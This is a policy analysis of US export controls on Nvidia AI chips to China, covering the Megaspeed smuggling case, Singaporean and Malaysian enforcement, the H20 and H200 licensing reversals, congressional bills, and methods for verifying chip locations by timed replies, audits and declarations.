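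Serial numbers can help establish where a chip came from, but only if the companies that handled it disclose their records. Gill's *Jensen Huang Said Blackwell Racks Wouldn't Fit In A 'Pocket Or Backpack'* describes loan filings for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that a service provider to Megaspeed had pledged as collateral. The rack was at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Bloomberg traced its serial number to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, which declined to identify the original buyer. Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had sent the hardware.

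Counting the chips also can't establish who controls the company. American investigators are examining whether Megaspeed is Chinese in practice, in which case it could have broken the rules even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Nvidia says Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders, while C4ADS describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Speedmatrix pledged its equipment as collateral to a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba that had financed it, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). A company can borrow from a customer without being under its control, so investigators would need the contracts and bank records to know how much influence Alibaba had.

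### Why Washington took so long

By the middle of 2025, American officials had noticed the company, visited a site, requested sales records and interviewed its chief executive. The Bureau had enough evidence to proceed, according to the press report that Business Today summarises. The case was delayed when officials had to decide what to do with that evidence.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department on 15 November 2026 of delaying action despite repeated warnings. Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China’s access* reports some support for her from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months, but Commerce had not. A Republican, Cotton (2025), had also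 warned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the company in a letter of 13 October 2025.

The Commerce and Justice Departments reply that the criminal investigation is continuing and that the administration has charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations. A slow criminal case doesn't fully answer Cantwell, however, because officials need much less proof to blacklist a company than to convict it. To add a company to the Entity List, they need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy interests (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

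According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury can add a company by majority vote. State, Defense and the Treasury would have had three of the five votes, enough for a majority. If Bessent's account is right, either the committee did not vote, or the Treasury did not take part and the remaining supporters fell short of a majority. Commerce chairs the committee. The government has not published what happened there.

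Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed about two weeks after the scandal broke, while the criminal case was still open. The department had no obvious new resources in those two weeks, only much more political pressure, which suggests that the earlier delay was mostly a choice. Prosecutors might reasonably have wanted to delay the listing, since it can prompt suspects to destroy records or move goods, but Megaspeed knew of the American interest by June 2025, and newspapers reported the investigation that October.

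The reason for that choice is less clear. Commerce had added no companies to the list since October 2025, and Reuters reported that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 others to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Megaspeed may therefore have benefited more from a general freeze than from special protection. Cantwell suspects a financial motive, because the government collects a 25 per cent fee on certain Nvidia chips sold to China. But that fee would not directly reward officials for protecting a buyer in Singapore.

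The terms of the Justice Department's request for a pause would help decide between these accounts. If Justice asked the Bureau to postpone a listing, and prosecutors then issued subpoenas or searched premises, the departments' explanation would be much stronger. Cantwell's charge would be stronger if the request covered only the Bureau's investigation and committee records showed that Commerce had blocked a vote. It would also help to know what permission Nvidia received to continue shipping. Investigators sometimes let suspicious goods through so that they can track them, but if they did so here, there should be records of the tracking.

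The listing also came too late to affect chips Megaspeed already had. By then, the new licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia had taken effect. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that the listing adds almost nothing because Commerce left out a designation that would extend it to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies and officials will now presumably refuse Megaspeed's licence applications.

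### Singapore's investigation

Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but it can prosecute companies that lie to a server supplier about who will use the equipment. In February 2025, after an anonymous tip, police raided 22 locations and charged three men with fraud, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. By July 2026, Singapore had charged four individuals and companies. It opened its investigation, which included Megaspeed, without a request from Washington, and learned that the United States was interested in the company only during a check in June 2025.

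The police questioned Huang on the day of that check and impounded her passport. They then had trouble tracing the servers, which the companies had sent through Singapore to Malaysia. To establish whether the servers had travelled further, the police needed foreign records, particularly information from Super Micro. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that Singapore asked American officials for help in July 2025 and several more times from September, but received little. Super Micro says that it cooperated and that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to RedState's *Singapore’s Nvidia Revelations Raise New Questions About Commerce’s Paused Chip Probe* (2026).

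In February 2026, the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. Their investigation of the company and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

Singapore had police and was willing to use them, but it could not obtain the foreign records. It needed American help to check the company's statements, and the United States in turn needed Singapore's help to check the company. The Justice Department may have given so little help because it was protecting its own investigation. If so, protecting that investigation meant that Singapore let a central figure leave before it had the records it wanted.

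Singapore's reliance on fraud law also limits what it can prosecute. If a supplier knows the real destination, as prosecutors allege a Super Micro co-founder did in the American case, it is harder to argue that the buyer deceived them. Singapore could write broader export rules, but it has an interest in remaining an easy place to trade. It also wants to avoid a reputation as a smuggling route. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that the government was working on a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement", as quoted in The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

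### Malaysia's rules and interests

Malaysia has had more direct legal power over the movement of these chips since July 2025, when it began to require permits to export, re-export or tranship high-performance American AI chips. But it does not require a licence to import them, and data centres do not have to disclose their customers. Customs officers can therefore check a declared export against a permit, but they have no full record of the chips that should still be in the country. Megaspeed also bought most of its chips before the rule began, and any that left Malaysia before then would not have needed the new permit.

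Malaysian officials were reluctant to investigate. On 12 November 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said there were no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. If the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, Johari said, "I cannot see what law" would apply (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). The next day, the ministry announced that it was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country. Officials could evidently have made at least this check earlier. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that the ministry also denied having cleared the company.

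Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Singapore had said in March 2025 that it had asked Malaysia for information about server shipments, though that request may have been informal or may not have named Megaspeed.

Johari now wants a law requiring data centres to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. It would cover only chips subject to American controls, and The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) says the government expects to introduce the bill in 2027. The ministry does not yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers. Many operators provide only the building and power, so they may not know who uses the chips either.

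*Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) notes that electricity use alone will not give officials a reliable chip count. At the power draw of an H100 server, 50,000 chips would use about 64 megawatts before cooling. That load would be obvious at a single site, but it is less than 5 per cent of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and chips in storage use no power. If officials also had import figures, they could compare a buyer's chips with its power supply, as the Americans did with OBON. They would need serial numbers and site visits to check an owner's explanation for a gap, and Johari has not said whether the law will provide for either.

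Malaysian officials already visit data centres as part of regular monitoring, including some where Speedmatrix is a tenant. It is unclear whether they have enough inspectors, but more visits would be of limited use without a list of the chips that should be there.

Malaysia also has a lot to lose from strict enforcement. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. But the United States is Malaysia's largest foreign investor and can refuse to license the chips that new data centres need, which gives Malaysia a reason to cooperate.

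On 24 November, the day after the American listing, the trade ministry announced that Malaysia's investment agency would advise every data-centre operator not to host or serve the seven companies. Malaysia did this without a new law or more inspectors. It might have done so a year earlier if Washington had blacklisted Megaspeed then.

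## US and Chinese reversals on which chips may be sold

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the United States stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed them again, and then made it possible to sell a much more powerful one. The orders given to the Bureau of Industry and Security changed far faster than its resources did. Legal sales stopped almost immediately when Washington tightened its rules, and they barely recovered when it loosened them because Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy.

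### A worldwide rule that nobody enforced

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, the rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers. Nineteen low-risk destinations could buy more or less freely, twenty-five embargoed ones, including China, could buy effectively nothing, and every other country could buy up to a limit. Companies had until 15 May to comply, a deadline that OBON and Megaspeed apparently hurried to beat.

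Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and harmed diplomatic relations. Jeffrey Kessler, the Bureau's head, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a replacement that would have required the largest foreign buyers to invest in American data centres, but it withdrew the draft within weeks (Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*). The department formally rescinded the old rule only in November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, and wrote that the rule "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

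This resembles forbearance in Holland's sense, because the non-enforcement was deliberate and Kessler could have ended it with another instruction. But Holland also requires that the state could have enforced the law, and nobody knows whether the Bureau could have, because Kessler's order came before its capacity could be tested. Its licensing unit had no more positions than a decade earlier, and under the rule it would have received applications from all over the world and needed a running count of the chips in well over a hundred countries.

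### The H20

In April 2025 the administration in effect banned sales to China of Nvidia's weakened H20 chip. The H20 brought in $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended that month, and Nvidia warned that the ban would cost it $8 billion in sales the following quarter (Malay Mail's *Nvidia scores US export licence win, clears path for AI chip sales* (2025)).

American officials insisted throughout that spring's trade talks that the H20 was not up for discussion, but in July they promised Nvidia its licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then acknowledged that the ban had been "a negotiating chip" in talks where the United States wanted more Chinese rare-earth minerals (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*).

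The licences took almost another month. Officials blamed the Bureau's licensing backlog, which they called the worst in three decades (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*). Weak capacity usually hinders restrictions, but here it delayed a decision to relax one. The backlog may not fully explain the delay, since news of the first licences came two days after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump.

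By then the Chinese government had its own objections. It cited security concerns and told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, which left about 700,000 H20s without a buyer, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Nvidia earned about $50 million from the H20 in the quarter to October 2025 (Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025)), roughly 1 per cent of what it had earned from the chip in the spring.

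### The terms of the H200 rule

On 8 December 2025, the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Until then, officials had reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, which in practice meant refusing them. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips below two limits.

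The first limit is on total processing performance, or TPP, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. TPP must be under 21,000, and an H200's is about 16,000. The second limit is on memory bandwidth, which must be under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

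For each chip model, exporters can send China no more than half as much processing power as they have shipped to American customers. The cap counts every American sale since the model's launch, so it started high. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), put the initial cap at about 900,000 H200-equivalents. IAPS expected it to rise by 150,000 a quarter at first, then level off as American customers moved to newer chips.

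The exporter must also certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users.

Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications. The laboratory can have no stake in the sale, and it may test a sample of its own choosing. This guards against an exporter sending chips more powerful than the H200. The testing requirement also brings chips made in Taiwan into the United States, where the government charges a 25 per cent tariff on them. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but bringing the chips into the country first lets the government present its fee as a tax on imports. IAPS estimates that the fee could raise at most $6.75 billion, which implies a price of about $30,000 per chip.

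The last group of conditions concerns the buyer. Military and intelligence users may not have the chips or use them remotely. The buyer must describe how it will guard the site and screen its customers, and the exporter must give the Bureau a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips must also promise not to pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without the Bureau's permission.

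### Strict terms, weak enforcement

IAPS argues that these terms are strict on paper but that the Bureau can enforce few of them. An American customer whose order is late might complain, but would have to show that a Chinese sale caused the delay. Foundries have no reason to report how they divide their capacity. Once the chips are in China, the Bureau cannot switch them off and would struggle to detect logins by forbidden users.

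The Bureau could punish a buyer by refusing it more chips. IAPS thinks this threat is weak, because a company might buy hundreds of thousands at once and not need more. The licences were smaller, allowing each buyer up to 75,000 chips according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, so a large company would have had some reason to keep its promises if the Bureau could find out about a breach.

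The Bureau lacks access to data centres in China and has no way to see who uses them. More licensing staff would not solve this, and the Bureau expected the rule to add only about 100 applications a year to the 30,000 or so it already handles. Kessler's officials presumably knew of these limits when they wrote the conditions. The enforcement gap is therefore a real lack of capacity, but the administration chose to allow sales that depended on promises it could not check.

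### What Washington approved

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the Bureau's licensing records. Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Bureau had approved 879,868 (Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). The approved chips have roughly as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. If they had all arrived, legal sales would have given China more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled in by the end of 2025.

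The total is close to IAPS's estimate of the volume cap, so the cap may be the main reason the Bureau approved only a quarter of the requests. If so, it had more effect than any other condition. It is also among the easiest conditions to check, because it depends mostly on the exporter's sales records.

The customer checks seem to have excluded fewer buyers. About 31 per cent of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly linked to China's military. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The department replied that its licensing follows the January rule. That rule uses the export regulations' definition of a military user, so a company on the Pentagon's list can still qualify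 to buy the chips.

### How Beijing limits imports

Very few of the approved chips reached Chinese data centres. In May 2026 none had arrived, and in July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). Sales of all the licensed chips in the H200's product family then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*).

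| Period | Washington | Beijing | Nvidia's legal sales of these chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter to April 2025 | Allowed the H20 until April | Allowed it | $4.6 billion |
| May to mid-July 2025 | In effect banned the H20 | Allowed it | Almost none |
| August to October 2025 | Licensed the H20 | Told companies to stop buying | About $50 million |
| January to July 2026 | Licensed the H200 | Told companies to wait | Very few chips |
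| August to October 2026 | Licensed the H200 | Let in small quantities | $2.4 billion |

Either government could stop most of this trade alone, because Washington can order Nvidia not to sell and Beijing can order a handful of technology companies not to buy. Nvidia is a large American company that would lose a great deal by disobeying, and the Chinese buyers depend on Beijing's goodwill. Neither government would have to find anything hidden or act outside its own territory.

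China's economic planners and its industry ministry run the restrictions. In December 2025 they asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what for, and considered making permission depend on purchases of Chinese chips (Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). By July 2026, officials were telling companies they could buy a limited number of H200s to train models but should run the models on Chinese processors. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November, says several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

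The same report says that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Hong Kong is a separate customs territory, so goods can wait there without crossing the mainland's border. The government has not published its criteria for approval, and it is unclear what mainland customs officers do with unapproved shipments.

The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not have counted them as sold yet, or some may have reached Hong Kong through other companies. Reuters's two unnamed sources may also have overstated the number.

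Beijing has been much more tolerant of the black market. Small quantities of H200s have entered through brokers, and selling smuggled chips is still not an offence in China. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000, or over $110,000 per chip) on the mainland, three times its price a year earlier. China's own restrictions have therefore increased the reward for smuggling. Beijing's conduct suggests that it wants enough American chips for its leading developers while keeping most of the market for Chinese chipmakers, since it would presumably act against the brokers if it wanted none.

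### The case for flexibility

Bessent argues for flexible controls on the grounds that they can be traded for concessions. "They had things we wanted, we had things they wanted", he said of the talks in which the US traded away the H20 ban. China agreed to sell more rare earths, but Washington also lifted other controls in the same exchange, including some on chip-design software, so it is hard to say how much of China's concession was in return for the H20. Lifting a control does not show a lack of political will if the government imposed it in order to trade it.

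The reversals also harm American allies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and argues that countries in the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands and Japan, cannot plan around it. If Washington asks a Dutch minister to give up ASML's sales for security reasons, the minister can reasonably wonder whether the Americans will trade away their own restrictions soon afterwards.

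Huang and Kessler make a commercial argument. Huang has called the controls a failure that helped Huawei become Nvidia's main Chinese rival, and has warned that Nvidia could lose its lead if Chinese developers learn to use Huawei's chips. Kessler said that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)). On this view, a Chinese developer who uses Nvidia's chips and software remains dependent on the United States, and Huawei loses a customer.

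Beijing appears to agree that importing American chips would make China dependent on them, which is why it limits imports. Those limits undermine the US strategy, which works only if China lets the chips in. Chinese officials have tried to admit enough chips to help with training but too few to hurt Huawei. American sales on those terms would strengthen China's best developers but do little to keep the country dependent.

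Opponents also reject the idea that the H200 is old enough to sell safely. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026)). The Institute for Progress, another think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H200's generation. Blackwells have since been replacing them, so this objection weakens with time. The number of chips sold matters more than their age. IAPS calculated that 900,000 H200s would equal about two years of Chinese AI chip production, or about one year if Epoch AI's higher estimate of Huawei's output is right.

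### Two attempts to bind the president

Congress first tried to limit the president's discretion through the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers 15 days to claim advanced chips before a company could sell them to China (MeriTalk's *Senators Push GAIN AI Act to Prioritize US Access to AI Chips*). The Senate included it in its defence bill, which passed 77 to 20 in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the final text, released on 7 December (Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025)). Trump announced the H200 sales the next day.

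According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, the core principles of GAIN AI went into the H200 rule. The rule's condition on American supply does resemble GAIN AI, but GAIN AI would have let customers claim the chips themselves, while the rule has the exporter certify that no customer is waiting. IAPS says the Bureau cannot check this kind of assurance.

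Later that December, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act. The bill would require the administration to notify Congress before approving AI chip sales to China and several other countries. Congress would have 30 days to block a sale by joint resolution, much as it can with major arms sales. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a complaint that the bill would limit Trump's authority, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The committee approved it anyway in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

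The Senate put its own version into the defence bill in July. Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to get the provisions removed, as Nvidia had successfully done the year before. This time the White House added language on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres, although it did not endorse the bill (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). The scandal over Huang in November made it harder to side with Nvidia, and Democrats had just won both chambers. But the January vote and the Senate's July decision came before either event, so the scandal and the election probably strengthened support that already existed.

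Eastland reported that by 4 December congressional leaders had accepted the Act for the same defence package as the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which Congress had yet to pass.

### What a statute adds

The Bureau issued the H200 rule on a Tuesday, and it took effect that Thursday. Export control law exempts such rules from the usual public comment period, and IAPS pointed out that nothing in law prevented another rule from allowing Blackwell sales in the same way. The Overwatch Act would forbid sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised ban as permanent. If the ban lasts only 18 months and the president signs the bill at the end of December, it could expire in mid-2028, about half a year before Trump's term ends.

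The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would close off ways around a ban. It would cancel existing licences for China and forbid blanket approvals. The 21,000 TPP limit would apply to older chips, but any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 would fall under the strictest category if its TPP were 4,800 or more. Nvidia could therefore not design a new chip to fit just under the old limit, as it did with the H20. The Bureau could not change these thresholds until two years after the administration sends Congress a strategy on AI competition with China. Even then, it would need a majority vote of the committee of departments that reviews export policy.

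Such detail makes the law slow to correct, because Congress would have to amend it if the thresholds turned out to cover harmless chips or miss dangerous ones. The best argument for leaving the details to an agency is Kessler's, that controls should change with technology. The Senate text also exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Chinese companies had already ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card by October 2026, so the exemption's effect may depend largely on how officials classify such products.

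Congress would also find it hard to overrule a determined president. The president can veto a joint resolution blocking a sale, and an override needs two-thirds of both chambers. The Senate text instead requires Commerce to certify that a sale will not help China's military or harm American supply. Commerce would be certifying its own decisions, and it would still have no inspectors in Chinese data centres.

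Even so, the certification would give Congress the application, the buyer's name and the department's analysis at least 30 days before officials could approve a licence. The public did not learn how many H200s the Bureau had approved until November 2026, six months after the last approvals in the records. Those approvals were legal because the administration had changed the rule first. If Congress sets the terms by statute, an administration that wants to sell Blackwells during the ban will have to ask Congress to change the law or openly break it.

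## Verifying where a chip is

American officials rely on paperwork and site visits to locate exported chips, and the smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly used dummy servers to get past an inspection. Officials can also estimate how far away a chip could be by timing its reply to a message, because no signal can travel faster than light. Researchers have shown that this works cheaply when the chip's owner cooperates, but nobody has shown that it works against a well-equipped smuggler. Nvidia announced a tool of this kind in December 2025 but did not require customers to use it until 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive was due to answer questions from Congress.

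### How a reply time limits distance

Brass and Aarne argued for timed replies in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). GPS is far more precise, but its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. Locating a chip from nearby phone masts or wifi routers would typically need an extra antenna, whereas a timed reply probably needs no new hardware.

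Before sale, the manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate that lets others check signatures made with that key. Later, a trusted server called a landmark, whose location is known, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the signature. The landmark records how long the round trip took and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip and was not prepared in advance. An unsigned design note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests making about 20 measurements and keeping only the shortest, because a busy network can delay a reply but never speed it up.

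During the round trip, the signal has to travel to the chip and back. If t is the round-trip time, v the speed of the signal and d the distance to the chip, then 2d cannot exceed v × t, so

d ≤ v × t / 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in empty space and about 200 in optical fibre. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply 8 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip is at most 200 × 8 / 2 = 800 kilometres away if the signal went through fibre, and at most 1,200 kilometres away if it travelled at the full speed of light. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,200 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. The larger limit is safer for enforcement, because a smuggler could use a radio link, which is faster than fibre. The 8 milliseconds also include the time the chip takes to compute its signature, which can make the chip seem farther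 away than it is, but not closer.

A quick reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a slow network. *D-GATE* (2023), a study of how to restrict software to certain places, reports a round trip of 18.5 milliseconds between Paris and Madrid, which are 1,052 kilometres apart. The formula's limit for that time in fibre is 1,850 kilometres. At the same pace, a chip in Bangkok, about 1,400 kilometres from Singapore, would take about 25 milliseconds to answer the Singapore landmark. The limit would then be about 2,500 kilometres, so the reply would not rule out China even though the chip was where it should be.

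Officials can check a chip's location by timing its replies to landmarks, which are servers at known locations. They need landmarks close to the data centres they are checking, above all near the borders of restricted countries. The Taiwan Strait is only about 180 kilometres wide on average, so a chip must reply to a landmark in Taiwan within roughly a millisecond to show that it is there and not on the mainland. Each reply puts the chip inside a circle around the landmark, and with several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

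### Results of published trials

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements, from an attempt to confirm the locations of rented Nvidia chips. For a B200, 169 measurement points around the world timed their connections to the machine. The researchers discarded one point because its result was physically impossible, and the others placed the chip within 44 kilometres of the data centre where the provider said it was. The nearest point had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, so the chip could be at most 79 kilometres of fibre away from it. The timings also ruled out all eleven false locations the researchers tested.

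The error was larger where landmarks were further away. The timings placed an older V100 within 270 kilometres of its declared site. In a weaker run with only 30 landmarks, the tightest limit was 3,168 kilometres, and the timings alone could not distinguish Sofia, the claimed location, from Reykjavik. Earlier studies of ordinary computers, summarised in the design note, achieved errors of around 100 kilometres with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States, which is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China.

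Alpay and Alpay identified each chip by small, stable differences in how quickly its parts read memory, not by secret keys. They say their guarantee holds only for cooperative hosts. Other researchers have demonstrated the key-based method on Nvidia's H100 using rented Google servers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

### How a smuggler could defeat the test

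A timed reply only proves where the key is. If a smuggler copied the key out of a chip, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could answer every challenge while the chip worked in China. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risks, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that the key is on the chip itself and is very small and hard to remove. But Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design the system protecting the key to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. The tools they mention, such as focused ion beams and laser microscopes, are found in specialist laboratories. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the attack thousands of times to hide a large shipment. A government laboratory might manage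 that, but a broker probably would not.

Tee and Happel suggest replacing the key with a fingerprint. Chips of the same model differ slightly, and those differences show up when a program makes many parts of a chip race to update one counter. On 24 rented H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time with one run and every time with two. However, each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract to work out the distance. An owner who made the program run 1 per cent faster than expected would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres if the signal travels through fibre.

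A smuggler could also make a chip appear closer than it is by using a private fibre line, which avoids the usual congestion and detours. This can work against versions of the method that convert delays into distances using typical internet speeds, which gives tighter estimates than using the speed of light. It fails if officials use the speed of light, but they then need more landmarks to get a useful answer.

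The most serious gap is that a chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that the method cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage, which is when smugglers usually act. A chip that has reached China can also stay disconnected from the landmarks. Officials would therefore have to treat a chip that doesn't reply as suspicious, which requires a register of exported chips and a limit on how long an owner may leave one disconnected.

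With such a register, timed replies would probably have helped in both large South-East Asian cases. A dummy server cannot sign a challenge, so Super Micro's customer would have had to explain why thousands of servers never replied. The chips that American officials found in boxes at Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary would not have replied either. Officials would still have had to find out why, but they could have asked about specific serial numbers.

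### Audits and company declarations

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections and timed replies as highly effective, and checks of export documents as much less effective. The methods differ most in how many chips they can cover.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | High, since someone has to visit | A small share of sites | The chips were there that day, if the auditor has a full list and tests them |
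| Company declaration | Very low | Every chip sold | A named company vouched for the location |
| Timed reply | Under $1 million for software, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks | Every chip that is running and connected | The chip's key was within a certain distance of a landmark |

The landmark estimate is based on 100 to 500 servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. An H100 costs roughly the same, so running the whole network for a year would cost about as much as buying a few hundred chips. Brass and Aarne had earlier estimated a total of under $1 million over several years, but for only a few dozen landmarks.

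Auditors can reduce their costs by sampling. If a tenth of a buyer's chips are missing, a random sample of 30 will include at least one missing chip about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96). If only 1 per cent are missing, the auditor needs a sample of about 300 for similar confidence. The sample has to be drawn from complete sales records, because an owner who has sold some chips will leave them off its own list. Nvidia's tally for Megaspeed was incomplete, so a sample drawn from it would also have excluded some chips.

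Avellar and Grunewald also propose requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. This would add little to normal maintenance, since one American computing centre already replaces about nine in every 2,000 chips a year because of faults. But diplomats would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a chip with a false serial number.

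A declaration is the weakest evidence of where a chip is, because a smuggler who sets up a shell company will also sign a false statement. Declarations are still useful to prosecutors, and Singapore's fraud cases depend on what buyers told server suppliers. A company with assets also has something to lose by lying. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the methods by timing chips' replies continuously and sending inspectors to sites where the results look wrong. This would suit the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has few agents abroad.

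### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is a program that data-centre operators install on their own servers. Nvidia presented it as a way to monitor the condition and inventory of chips. It can read information from the chips but cannot control them. From the Blackwell generation onward, it uses the built-in key to confirm that each chip is genuine. The Decoder reported that it estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. At first, installing it was optional.

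On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use the tool, so that the Commerce Department could audit the location and identity of their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a company that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Nvidia could presumably stop selling to that company, but this would not affect chips the company already had.

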